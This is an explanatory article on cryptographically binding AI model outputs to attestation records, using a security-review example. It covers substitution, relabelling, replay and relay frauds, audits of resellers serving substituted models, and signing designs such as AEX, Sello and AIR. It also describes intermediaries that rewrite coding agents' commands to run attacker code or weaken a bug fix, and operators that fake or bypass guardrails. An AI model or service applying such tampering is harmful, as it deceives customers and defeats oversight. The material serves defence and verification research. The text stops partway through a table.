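# Binding AI model outputs to their attestation records

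## What it means to tie an output to its record

Companies that run AI models for others return each output with the name of a model. The customer has no direct way to check that the named model produced the output. Some services and researchers therefore add a record made for that one output, which can be a signed statement, an attestation from the hardware, or a mathematical proof. A record helps only if it comes with a binding, a cryptographic tie that makes the check fail when somebody presents the record with a different output. The verifier is the customer, auditor or program that carries out the check, and the issuer is the party whose key signs the record.

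*What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?* (Kind, 2025) represents inference as O = M_P(I), where a model M with settings P turns an input I into an output O. A provider can tamper with any of these terms by rewriting the prompt before the model receives it, changing settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the wording is), running another model, or editing the answer on its way back. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways of tampering that save money, including running a smaller model at busy hours, storing weights at lower precision, reducing the reasoning budget, and reusing a cached answer to a similar earlier request.

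An intermediary could also tamper with outputs, as the provider could. Many customers buy access through a service that resells several companies' models. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* that such a service decrypts each request before sending it on over a second connection, so it can read and change whatever passes through in either direction.

### A security review

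Suppose a firm sells payment software, and a prospective customer wants to know whether version 5.0 is safe. The firm submits the code to an AI service and shows the customer the resulting security review. Mint's *What is FlashProve?*, an article on a proof system that Anthropic released in November 2026, describes a nearly identical case as a use for such proofs.

The request consists of the source code, an instruction to look for flaws that an attacker could exploit, and settings such as how long the model may reason. The output is a review of a few pages that reports one serious flaw and several small ones. The cover lists model A, an expensive model with a good reputation for this work, as the author. The review comes with a record, a small file from the AI service. The customer wants to conclude that model A, properly configured, read this version of the code and wrote the review. The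 customer can't check this by repeating the experiment, because the firm keeps its code secret.

### The cryptographic parts

A hash is a short, fixed-length digest of data, and it is infeasible to find a second input with the same digest. The common SHA-256 function produces 256-bit digests. If the firm changes "serious" to "minor" anywhere in the review, the digest is completely different. A record can therefore contain the digest instead of the review.

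For a digital signature, the issuer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. The software firm does not have the AI service's private key, so it cannot alter the service's record or make up a new one. The service itself, however, can sign anything, true or false.

A commitment is a short value that fixes data now so that others can check later that nobody has changed them. The firm could publish a commitment to its code on the day it releases version 5.0, and the AI service could publish a model commitment, which fixes the weights of model A (the billions of numbers that training produced). Wang and Tian (2026) note in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* that a bare hash provides binding but not secrecy, because an outsider who can guess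 the data can hash the guess and compare. Mixing in a secret random value before hashing prevents outsiders from confirming a guess this way.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. If the AI service runs its review program inside a TEE, its own staff should be unable to edit the review before it leaves the TEE.

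The hardware takes a hash, called a measurement, of the software loaded into the TEE, and the customer can compare it with the hash of the program that the service has published. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models running in TEEs, explains that the measurement captures the machine's state at launch. The company also makes a separate public commitment to the model's weights and ties this commitment to the server.

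A quote is a hardware-signed statement containing the measurement and a small field that the software can fill. The review program could fill that field with the hash of its own public key. The customer would then know that a signature under this key comes from that program, running in a genuine TEE.

A nonce is a random value, used only once, that the verifier sends to check that the answer is new. If a customer picks a nonce on Monday and finds it in the signed part of the record, the record was signed no earlier than Monday. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes the same exchange for checks on whole machines, where the nonce prevents an attacker from replaying a quote made before the machine was compromised.

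With these parts the service can assemble a record R and sign it:

R = (H(request), H(output), model identifier, configuration, nonce, time), with signature σ = Sign(private key, R)

H stands for the hash function. The verifier first checks σ with the issuer's public key, then recomputes the hashes of the request and the review and compares them with those in R. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) details this procedure for existing chat services. Without the comparison, the signature doesn't tie the review to R, because σ stays valid for R whatever document accompanies it. In the example, the customer doesn't have the code, so the design must allow the request hash in R to be compared with the firm's published commitment instead.

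### Four frauds that a genuine signature can miss

Suppose the service issues something weaker, with a signature that covers only the sentence "security review completed for this firm". The model's name appears beside it in an unsigned field. The service also supplies a quote showing that an approved program is running in a genuine TEE somewhere. All the cryptography is sound, and the customer's software reports a valid signature.

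Substitution means presenting a different output under a genuine record. For example, the firm could delete the paragraph on the serious flaw and send the customer the shortened review. The signed sentence would be equally true of both versions, and the customer has no digest to check the text against.

In relabelling, the output and the record are both genuine, but somebody presents them as the work of another model, configuration or service. Suppose model B wrote the review at a tenth of the price, and the firm or an intermediary changes the unsigned model field from "B" to "A". A signature over the hash of the review would not detect the change, because the text is the same. The signature must also cover the model's identifier.

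Replay means presenting an old record and output as new. Suppose model A reviewed version 4.0 of a firm's code a year ago and found nothing serious. The firm has since rewritten its payment module and now presents that review as one of version 5.0. The text, model and signature are all authentic, so the customer can detect the replay only if the signed record includes a hash of the reviewed code or a nonce the customer supplied.

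A relay attack is harder to detect. The AI service claims to run model A on an attested machine but runs model B on an ordinary server. When the customer sends a challenge, the service forwards it to a genuine attested machine elsewhere and returns that machine's quote as its own. The quote contains the right nonce and measurement, but it did not come from the computer that wrote the review. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats this as the main threat to attestation of a machine's location. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which the attacker starts a TEE on a machine they can physically access, obtains a genuine report from it, and presents that report with certificates published by a respected organisation. Verification passes because the verifier cannot detect that the report and the certificates come from different machines.

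A nonce stops replay but not relay, since the borrowed machine can answer the fresh challenge. The remedy is to tie the quote to the work. In Wang and Tian's design for attested intermediaries, a single piece of evidence covers the challenge, the measurement and the public key that will later verify the final record. An impostor with a borrowed quote would then also need a signature from the matching private key, which never leaves the other machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026) instead has one TEE encrypt the nonce under a key that only TEEs on the same physical machine can derive, so decryption fails if the challenge was relayed to another machine.

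In each of the four frauds, the fraudster changes a fact that the issuer left outside the signed bytes, which doesn't require breaking a signature. Separately, some cryptographic schemes let a skilled attacker fit a genuine record to a second message or key.

### Five questions for the verifier

A check that is to stop all four has to answer the following.

1. Is this the same output? The verifier hashes the review in hand and compares. Both sides must first agree on what exactly to hash, because a review pasted into a PDF no longer consists of the bytes that the service sent.

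2. Did this request, under this configuration, produce it? Attestation of the program does not settle this. Wang and Tian stress that a measurement establishes which program is running, and leaves open what a particular request authorised and what the program then did. Their client keeps its own copy of the request and derives the expected hashes from that copy, never from objects that arrive with the record. Wu and colleagues show why the caution is in order. Of the 20 intermediaries they tested, four returned calls to outside tools although the request had switched tools off. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments in which services count text) than the official service did for identical requests. The surplus may be hidden instructions or creative bookkeeping; from outside nobody can tell.

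3. Which model does the record name, and how does the verifier know that model's identifier? "Model A" is a label, and anyone can print a label. A commitment to the weights is much better, but then the customer needs a trustworthy source for the fact that this particular value belongs to model A. Mathematical proofs have the same gap. In the scheme that *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes, the verifier computes Verify(architecture, x, y, Com(W), π) from the request x, the output y, the commitment Com(W) to the weights and the proof π. It accepts if some weights W open the commitment and make the declared architecture produce y from x. The name under which the company sells the model appears nowhere in the formula.

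4. Who or what vouches for the record? It may be the service, the maker of the chip, or a proof that needs no trusted signer. Song objects to signed receipts on the ground that they come from the very party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The objection bites when the service is the suspect. When the suspect is the software firm, which does not hold the service's key, it has much less force.

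5. When did the service make it, and for whom? A nonce from the customer gives an earliest possible date. It has to travel from the customer through the firm to the service and back, and a nonce that the firm picked for itself would assure only the firm. The client in Wang and Tian's protocol also confirms each record once and marks the request as done, so that a second presentation of the same record fails.

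### What an audit of unofficial services found

The worry about names is practical. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs" (an API is the interface through which programs call a service). These third-party services sell access to well-known models, often in regions where the developer does not offer it, without documenting where they send the requests. The paper calls the security property at stake "model provenance integrity", the tie between the advertised model and the system that answers.

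To find such services, they began with papers accepted at the 2024 ICLR and ACL conferences that had public code. Of the 92 projects that called commercial language models, 21 used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for the addresses of those APIs to find more projects and more addresses, and repeated the search until no new ones appeared. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them published at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

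Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the services, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. A fingerprinting tool called LLMmap sent each endpoint selected questions and matched the answers against a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised.

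Chance does not explain a figure that large. In a controlled trial with known models behind six test endpoints, the tool wrongly flagged honest service in 3% of decisions, which would produce about one false alarm in every 24 decisions. The true error rate may be higher, because the trial copied substitutions that the audit had already found. Four of the eleven mismatches point to a different developer's model, such as GPT-5 requests answered in the style of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The other seven point to another model from the same developer, and in two of these the substitute is the larger model: GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. That looks more like careless routing, or an imprecise tool, than theft. Even the GLM match is uncertain, because the two endpoints concerned scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics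 competition, far closer than a model of that size should come. The audit supports the claim that endpoints in this market often don't serve the model they name, but it is weaker evidence of which model they serve instead.

The largest performance gap was on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through all three shadow APIs, a gap of up to 47.21 percentage points. Yet these endpoints passed the fingerprint test. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning budget cut or switched off. If so, a record with the correct model identifier but no configuration details would have been true, even though the customer received answers that were wrong more often than right.

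Other audits have had similar results. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues had earlier found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models produced outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. Wu and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They flagged seven of ten cheap intermediaries for behaviour unlike the official service, and two of ten that charged the official price or more. With samples this small, the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they retested 35 pairings of service and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag.

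That instability limits what the customer with the security review can learn from any outside test. An audit describes a service over some weeks, but the customer needs to know about one document. Zhang and colleagues say that a pass means only that the test found no evidence of substitution, which does not prove authenticity.

### Four views of what a record must rest on

Engineers who want a record for every output disagree about what should make it trustworthy. Some consider the service's own signature enough, as in Guan's AEX, because a customer who trusts the service mainly needs protection from everyone in between. Others want the signing key kept inside attested hardware, so that the customer relies on the chip maker and a published program instead of the service's word. A third group wants a mathematical proof, such as FlashProve supplies, that the committed weights produced this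 output from this request, but the proof takes many times the original computation. A fourth group would have someone with access to the weights re-run all or part of the work and compare the results. This takes far less computation than a proof, but the verifier must trust whoever does the re-running.

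## First view: a signature from the service is enough

Under the first view, the company that runs the model signs each answer together with the request it answers, and the customer checks the signature on arrival. This requires a signing key and a few hashes, but no special hardware or access to the weights.

Customers have good reason to want protection from intermediaries. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, ran coding tasks through 28 paid and 400 free intermediaries. Nine of them (one paid, eight free) rewrote the model's commands so that the customer's computer would run an attacker's code. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post on the full study, describes two that hid the attack. One began its attack only after 50 requests. The other attacked only when the customer's program ran commands without asking for approval, and only on Rust or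 Go projects. Twenty trial requests would not have exposed the first, but a signature check would fail on its first altered answer. Such attacks may be rarer among better-known resellers. Wu and colleagues confirmed no injected content in 3,332 answers from their 20 intermediaries, though their harmless stand-alone requests may not have triggered any.

A tiny alteration can be effective. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put their own tampering intermediary between a coding assistant and the model. In one trial, the model correctly repaired a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, and the intermediary changed one line so that the site would stop neutralising malicious input. Every test still passed, and the assistant reported a verified fix. On a larger set of programming problems, 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests had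 the weakened behaviour.

Services already return some of what a record would contain. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) reviews the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs as of April 2026. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic report which service tier handled a request, and OpenRouter reports which model answered after a fallback. None of the eight documented a portable record of how it handled an individual answer.

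### One extra field

Guan's AEX ("attestation extension") adds such a record to existing services. Most of them exchange JSON, a text format of named fields and values. The customer adds a field called `attestation` to the request, and the service returns its usual answer with a signed object in a field of the same name. The rest of the answer keeps its format, so existing programs still work. If the customer marks the record as required, a service that cannot supply one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

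The signed claim is deliberately narrow: a trusted issuer declares that this output belongs to this request.

Two programs can write the same JSON object differently. A gateway that reorders the fields, or writes 1.0 for 1, changes the bytes and therefore the hash, although the content is the same. AEX avoids these false alarms by hashing a canonical form of the object. This form follows a published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which fixes field order, spacing and number format. An object without a unique canonical form, such as one that contains the same field name twice, cannot receive a valid record.

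The request commitment is

r = H(tag, JCS(BoundRequestInput(R, B, N)))

H is SHA-256 applied to the listed items in order. R is the request without its `attestation` field, B describes which parts of the request the customer wants to protect, and N is an optional nonce to guard against replay. The tag is a fixed label that keeps a hash made for one purpose from passing as one made for another. BoundRequestInput is the object that holds B, N, and the protected parts of R.

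The customer chooses B from three modes:

- `full` protects the entire request.
- `top_level_exclude` protects everything except the fields the customer lists, such as a tracking number that a gateway adds.
- `top_level_include` protects only the fields the customer lists.

With `top_level_include`, AEX also hashes a list of the protected fields missing from the request, because a gateway might insert one. Suppose the customer protects `model`, `messages` and `tools`, but sends no `tools` field because the model should not call outside programs. If a gateway inserts one, `tools` is no longer on the service's list of missing fields, so the service's commitment differs from the customer's.

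Fields outside the list have no protection. If the customer leaves the reasoning effort setting off the list, an intermediary can lower the effort and the check still succeeds. Zhang and colleagues suspected that a cut like this caused the collapse in medical scores they measured. A customer who cares about quality should choose `full` wherever the gateways on the route allow it.

For an answer that arrives in one piece, the output commitment is H(tag, JCS(O)), where O is the answer without its `attestation` field. The issuer signs an object containing both commitments, its address, its key identifier and the nonce. The customer recomputes the commitments from the request sent and the answer received.

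The service's signature lets customers catch a common fraud by resellers. Suppose a reseller sells model A but quietly asks the developer for the cheaper model B. The developer signs a commitment to a request for B, but the customer has hashed a request for A, so the two values differ.

The full check requires the original request, which the prospective customer in the security review doesn't have. The customer can still verify the signature and confirm that nobody has edited the review since the service signed it. But the customer has to rely on the firm, or on an auditor who is allowed to see the code, to confirm that the request contained version 5.0.

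### Answers that arrive in pieces

Chat services usually send an answer in pieces while the model is still writing. If the service simply signed each piece on its own, an attacker could drop or reorder pieces and every remaining signature would still be valid. AEX links the pieces in a hash chain instead:

H_i = H(tag, i, JCS(C_i))

chain_0 = H(tag, r, e)

chain_i = H(chain_{i−1}, H_i)

C_i is the i-th piece, and e is the commitment to the request as the service ran it, which equals r if nobody rewrote the request. When a use of the hash includes a tag, that tag is unique to that use. After n pieces, the service signs chain_n and n, and attaches this final record to the last piece.

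Suppose a review is split into three pieces, where C_1 is "We found one serious flaw", C_2 is " in the payment module" and C_3 is " and four minor ones." The service signs chain_3 and the number of pieces, 3. The customer's program computes the chain in the same way from the pieces it receives.

| What arrives | First value that differs | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| C_1, C_2, C_3 | none | it succeeds |
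| C_1, C_3 (one piece dropped) | chain_2 | the chain ends after two steps, on a value other than the signed one |
| C_2, C_1, C_3 (two pieces swapped) | chain_1 | every later value differs as well |
| C_1, C_2 (stream cut off) | none so far | the final record never arrives |
| C_1, C_2, C_3, presented as the answer to another request | chain_0 | the chain starts from the wrong value |

An attacker who cuts the stream after C_2 could try to copy the final record from C_3 onto C_2. The program would then find that chain_2 doesn't match the signed chain_3 and reject the answer. It would also reject some harmless changes. If a gateway joins C_1 and C_2 into one piece, the final value changes even though the reader sees identical text.

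For long answers, the service can also sign checkpoints containing the chain value and count so far. If the connection fails just after a checkpoint on C_2, the customer knows that the first two pieces are genuine.

### Gateways that rewrite on purpose

A company may have good reasons to change what passes through its gateway, such as adding its own instructions to every request or removing personal data from answers. AEX lets a trusted gateway sign for its changes, so the verifier can tell them from silent tampering.

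When a gateway rewrites a request, it signs a transform receipt that contains the request commitments from before and after the change. The receipts must form an unbroken chain from r to e. They all use the customer's original binding mode and nonce, so no gateway can loosen the check. For answers, the AI service signs a receipt for its complete original output, and each gateway signs a receipt linking one complete version to the next. A gateway may also change the format, for instance by collecting a stream into one document.

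Suppose a gateway removes the names of internal servers from the security review. The verifier learns that this gateway changed the text, but not what the original contained. A gateway that removed the serious flaw would produce an equally valid chain. Guan acknowledges that a receipt does not show that a change was correct or reasonable. The customer has to decide beforehand which gateways to trust, and gets a signed record of the change from each one that altered the text.

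AEX forbids checkpoints once a gateway has changed the output. A checkpoint would attest to the first pieces of the original, but the customer has pieces of the edited version, and no receipt links part of one to part of the other. The customer has to wait for the final record before treating any of the text as verified.

Luo and colleagues avoid much of this machinery by signing less. Their scheme, sign-c, covers only the parts of an answer that a program acts on: the names and arguments of the model's tool calls, and the reason the model stopped. It caught every alteration in 439 tampering cases and rejected no honest traffic. Schemes that also signed the prose rejected answers that an intermediary had only reformatted. The only honest changes they tested were to field order and spacing, so sign-c may do worse with rejoined streams. It suits coding assistants, but it would not protect the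 security review, which is all prose.

### What the verifier reports

A bare "valid" or "invalid" would hide the difference between a lost connection and an attack. Guan recommends eight outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified complete | Every check succeeds |
| Verified prefix | A checkpoint is valid and the final record has not yet arrived |
| Truncated after verified prefix | A checkpoint was valid, but the final record is missing or unusable |
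| Truncated without final record | Pieces arrived, but the stream ended without a valid final record |
| Unattested or out of scope | The answer has no record to which the rules apply |
| Request mismatch | The record belongs to a different request |
| Key unavailable | The verifier cannot obtain the right public key |
| Tampered | The signature fails, the output differs or the receipts do not connect |

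A program can keep a verified prefix and request the rest, but it should discard a tampered answer. An "unattested" result needs the most care because an intermediary that cannot forge a record can still delete it. A program that expects a signature must therefore treat a missing one as a failure.

### Finding the key and deciding whom to trust

Under AEX, each issuer publishes its public keys at a standard address on its own website. The record contains the issuer's address and the key's identifier. Anyone can publish keys this way, so a successful lookup is no reason to trust the issuer. Guan lets the verifier decide which issuers to trust. The verifier might keep a list of trusted issuers or accept only an issuer whose address matches the service the verifier called.

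Matching addresses is risky when the customer buys through a reseller. The customer's program called the reseller, so it would accept the reseller's own signature on a substituted answer. It needs to get the developer's key through a channel that the reseller doesn't control. Luo and colleagues propose that the checking program either fetch the key directly from the developer's website or come with the key already installed. The program also records that this developer signs its answers. The check then fails visibly if an intermediary strips the signature, forges one or sends the request to another model. The intermediary can still refuse to deliver anything, but the customer will notice. The arrangement doesn't work if the reseller also distributes the checking program.

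Issuers replace their keys from time to time. Guan advises them to keep old public keys available for as long as customers may need to check records made with them. He also advises verifiers to limit how often they look up unknown keys, because an attacker could otherwise use made-up identifiers to trigger endless requests.

### Tests and timings

Guan built a prototype and connected it to a simulated AI service that didn't use a language model. All 60 automated tests passed, including tests with altered and truncated streams. He then timed five kinds of successful exchange, with 20 runs of each, and all 100 runs ended in complete verification. The median check took 0.495 milliseconds for an ordinary answer and 1.491 milliseconds for a stream with an output-transform receipt. Everything ran on one computer, so fetching keys took almost no time. The first fetch would take longer over the internet,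 but a customer can store the keys afterwards.

Luo and colleagues measured sign-c on new-api, a widely used gateway program. Signing, checking and encryption added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, while the model took a median of 17.8 seconds to answer. Computing overhead is therefore not a serious argument against signatures. Compatibility is less certain, since Guan's prototype has no independent implementations to test against.

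### A statement by the suspect

Guan notes that even with a valid AEX record, the answer may be false, and the service may have added hidden instructions, consulted private documents, or run different weights from the ones the customer expects.

The last of these leads to the main objection, which is that the AI service can run model B for a request that specified model A and sign the result anyway, and every check will succeed. Song raised this against signed receipts in general. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) makes the same complaint about AI agents (models that act by calling other programs and services), because the software that misbehaves also writes the log of its behaviour. Guan concedes that a record from a malicious issuer shows only that the issuer signed it.

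Defenders of signatures can reply that the suspect often lacks the signing key, as the software firm does in the security review. The nine intermediaries that injected code also lacked the developers' keys, as do the unofficial resellers of GPT and Gemini models. This reply works for models that only their developer runs, but not for open models such as Llama, which any hosting company can run on its own machines. The host of an open model is both the issuer and the obvious suspect, and every Llama endpoint that failed the test by Gao and colleagues could have signed its answers.

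A signature also makes the service accountable, because without one the company can deny that it produced an answer. A customer who later obtains a leaked log or a statement from a former employee can compare it with the company's signed claim. This works only if the record contains a claim specific enough to be false. A commitment to a request for model A doesn't quite amount to a statement that model A answered. Schmalbach proposes fields that would make that statement: the requested model and the one that served the request, the service tier requested and received, any fallback, and the reasoning effort. A service could put these fields in its answer, where the AEX signature would cover them.

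A signature deters lying only if somebody can detect the lie and find the liar. The repeated audit by Wu and colleagues showed that outside tests of a model's behaviour give unstable results, so a service that occasionally substitutes a cheaper model has a fair chance of escaping notice. Finding the liar can also be hard. Of the 17 unofficial services that Zhang and colleagues identified, only one held a valid company registration, and four had shut down by the time they wrote. Accountability is therefore a strong reply when the service is run by a large developer with a reputation to lose, but a weak one when the host is anonymous.

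In practice, providers don't sign their responses. Liu and colleagues found none that did in April 2026, and they call for a signature that covers the model's identifier, the tool call and a nonce. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, instead secure the intermediary with attested hardware, partly because customers cannot assume that providers will add anything. Signatures also wouldn't stop an intermediary from reading the traffic that passes through it. Liu and colleagues planted cloud credentials in the traffic they sent through the free intermediaries, and somebody used credentials that had passed through seventeen of them.

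### Receipts signed by the receiving party

Figuera's protocol, Sello, addresses the problem of the self-interested signer by having someone else sign. When an agent books a flight or changes a file, the service that receives the call issues a signed receipt for it. Neither the agent nor the company that runs it holds the signing key.

The agent presents an authorisation token, a signed permit that contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner. The signature prevents the agent from substituting a different key. The service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt with the type of action, the hashes of its input and output, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs the encrypted version and submits it to a public log, where entries can be added but not changed without detection. The owner later searches the log for the token's hash, checks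 each signature and decrypts the receipts.

Sello also deals with stolen keys. A thief could sign false receipts and backdate them to before the theft. When the owner's program applies a revocation, it therefore ignores the date in the receipt and uses the time the log recorded the entry. It rejects anything logged at or after the revocation. Forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation still pass.

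On a laptop, the median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one, excluding the time to send it to a public log. But a receiving service can collude with the company that runs the agent. An agent that calls no outside service leaves no receipts, so it looks the same as one that did nothing. The log's operator can return ten matching receipts and withhold ten others, and the ten it returns will still pass every check. Figuera also reports that no service had adopted Sello by May 2026 and sees no current incentive for one to do so.

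In the security review, a code-hosting site could sign a receipt when the AI service downloads version 5.0. The customer would have evidence about the code from a party with no stake in the review. But the receipt could not show which model read the code, or whether any model did.

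## Second view: the signing key must be held by attested hardware

A service that holds its own signing key can run model B, write "model A" in the record and sign it. Under the second view, nobody at the service holds the key. A program inside a TEE generates the key, writes each record and signs it. The service publishes the program's source code, so anyone can compute the expected measurement and compare it with the one in the hardware's quote.

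Suppose the published program hashes the weights it loads and copies that hash into every record. To present model B's review as model A's, the service would have to alter the program to write a false hash. The altered program would have a different measurement, and the customer's check would fail. The service could still refuse requests or switch the machine off, but it couldn't get a false record signed unless the program had a flaw.

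*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) makes this case for the logs that AI agents keep. A signature shows that some software held a certain key, but not which software it was. If an operator swaps the model or disables a safety filter, the altered software can keep signing well-formed records. Evidence about the software therefore has to come from a component that the operator can't rewrite.

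The argument is strongest for open models, where a plain signature gives the least assurance, because anyone can download the published weights of a Llama model and compute the hash that a truthful record would contain. A customer of a closed model can get that hash only if the developer publishes it.

Attested hardware still requires trust. Sokolov concedes that the customer must now rely on the chip maker's statements about its keys, on the supply chain, and on the independence of whoever judges the measurements. The customer must also assume that nobody has broken the TEE, for instance by a physical attack.

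### What an ordinary quote leaves out

An ordinary quote ties the software's measurement to a nonce from the verifier, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write it as

σ = Sign(sk, H(code), nonce)

where sk is a private key that the hardware protects. The formula contains no output. Suppose the AI service starts its review program at nine in the morning, obtains a quote, and produces fifty reviews during the day. The quote would be identical if the program had produced fifty different reviews. The software firm could attach it to a review that it had edited, or to one that it had written itself.

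The program can close this gap with the small field that software can fill. It can put a hash of each output there and request a new quote each time, or it can put a public key there once and sign every output with the matching private key.

### A new quote for every output

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that puts the hash in the attestation quote. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs against safety rules. A developer who offers an agent online can advertise a guardrail and then not run it. Users can't inspect the agent because the developer wants to keep the agent's instructions secret.

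1. The developer builds the public guardrail into a wrapper program f and loads f into a TEE, which measures it.
2. The program f then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. Everything that enters or leaves the agent passes through f.
3. When a user sends a request x, f runs the agent under the guardrail, obtains a response r, and computes d = Hash(x, r).
4. f requests a quote with d in the free field and returns the response and the quote to the user.
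5. The user verifies the hardware's signature, compares the measurement with the one computed from f's public code, and recomputes d from the request sent and the response received.

The hardware signs whatever value f supplies. The user can treat d as the hash of this response only because f's public code computes d that way and the measurement shows that f was running.

Jin and colleagues tested the check by altering a line of the guardrail (10 trials), a random byte of the quote (100 trials) and the response (100 trials). The check rejected every altered version. Any correct use of hashes and signatures would pass these tests, so they are stronger evidence that the code works than that it would stop a determined attacker. Jin and colleagues warn that a developer can run a guardrail faithfully and still trick it into approving bad answers.

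They also built a version for the messaging service Telegram, in which the agent itself requests the quote. This version leaves the question, x, out of the hash, so somebody could show a genuine answer under a different question. The agent also writes the text for attestation before it writes its chat message, and the two can differ. In the sample conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 into a new crypto token. The attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole", but the message on the screen continues after "No." with "You should not put the entire $20,000". A user who hashed the message on the screen would get a mismatch, even though nobody had tampered with it. In a sound design, the program that delivers the output computes the hash from the bytes it delivers.

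Sokolov applies the same idea to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that many computers contain. As a computer starts, it records a hash of each software component in the chip's registers. The chip can then sign the register values together with a short piece of outside data, and the result is called a quote. Unlike a TEE, a TPM doesn't shield a running program from the machine's owner, but its quotes have a similar form.

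In Sokolov's design, the outside data combines the hash of the agent's recorded outcome with a fresh nonce from the verifier. One register also holds a digest representing the model. Sokolov tested four cases.

| What the verifier receives | Result |
|---|---|
| A quote from the expected state, with a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A quote made after a different model digest entered the register | Contested: the signature is valid, but the register has the wrong value |
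| The quote from the first case, in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| The quote from the first case, with a different outcome | Rejected |

The experiment ran on one workstation with a software imitation of a TPM. The model digest was a placeholder, not the hash of a real model, and the test verifier didn't examine the chip maker's certificates. Sokolov explicitly makes no claim of hardware-rooted security based on the experiment. The experiment shows that the binding logic can distinguish between a swapped model, an old quote and a forged outcome.

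Neither design requires the verifier to run the model again, so both work when the model's output is partly random. But the verifier learns only that this output came with this attested state. Sokolov notes that a third party would need much more information to derive the same output independently, including the state of the random number generator and the exact numerical software.

### One quote for a key

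If a single quote certifies a signing key, the verifier has to check that the hardware signed the key and that the key signed the output.

Certifying a key saves only a little time compared with making a new quote for each response. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, Jin and colleagues needed about 98 milliseconds to make a quote and 5 milliseconds to check one. Their agent took 2.4 to 2.8 seconds to write a response, so a new quote each time added around 4%. Running inside the TEE added much more overhead, however the program uses quotes. Responses took 25% to 38% longer, and the server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104.

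Duddu and He measured both approaches on an Intel TEE with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU). In a task where several parties queried a private document, a hardware quote for each item added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. Signing with a key inside the TEE added 0.003% to 0.005%, about 24 times less. The percentages are small partly because a second model checked each answer for leaks, which took another 8.6 seconds. In a second task, hardware quotes took roughly 6 to 11 milliseconds per party, and signing with the key took about half a millisecond. Duddu and He argue that separate quotes would scale poorly, but they tested no more than six parties, and the added time was negligible at that size.

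They also describe a compromise for busy servers, which is to cover a batch of outputs with one quote. Suppose the program finishes four reviews whose hashes are L_A, L_B, L_C and L_D. It combines them in a Merkle tree, a structure that hashes values in pairs until one remains:

root = H(H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D))

The hardware signs only the root. The customer with review C receives L_D and H(L_A, L_B), recomputes the root and compares it with the quote. The other reviews stay secret if the program mixes random values into the hashes. The hardware's signature still covers each output, although the first customer in a batch may have to wait until the whole batch is finished.

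The stronger reason to prefer a quote for each output is that a signing key can be stolen. A thief who extracts it through a flaw in the program can sign records for any text on any computer, and each record will appear to come from the attested program. If every output needs its own quote, the thief must keep control of a genuine TEE that runs the approved program. A quote for the key also usually dates from when the program started, so it is poor evidence of when a later output was made.

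On the other hand, records signed with a key are easier to handle. The quote in the Telegram conversation is 6,484 characters long, whereas a typical record in the design described next is less than a kilobyte. The customer can check the quote once and only signatures after that. Both approaches depend equally on the program, because a flawed program can give the hardware a false hash as easily as it can sign one.

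### The fields of an AIR record

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) describes the design with a certified key in detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. This version dates from July 2026, expires in January 2027, and is not a standard.

An AIR record covers one request that one model processed. It has 16 required fields and two optional ones, and an Ed25519 signature (a common type of digital signature) covers them all. The signature shows only that the program wrote these values. Tsyrulnikov therefore sorts the fields into three classes according to what else can support them:

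- A self-asserted field has only the program's word behind it.
- An externally corroborable field can be compared with something the customer already has, such as the output.
- An attestation-corroborable field can be compared with the hardware's quote. Until the verifier does so, it counts as self-asserted.

| Field | Content | Class |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Name of the issuer | Self-asserted |
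| `iat` | Time when the inference finished | Self-asserted |
| `cti` | Unique 16-byte identifier for this record | Self-asserted |
| `eat_profile` | Fixed text that identifies the AIR format | Self-asserted |
| `eat_nonce` (optional) | Nonce from the verifier | Externally corroborable |
| `model_id`, `model_version` | Readable name and version of the model | Self-asserted |
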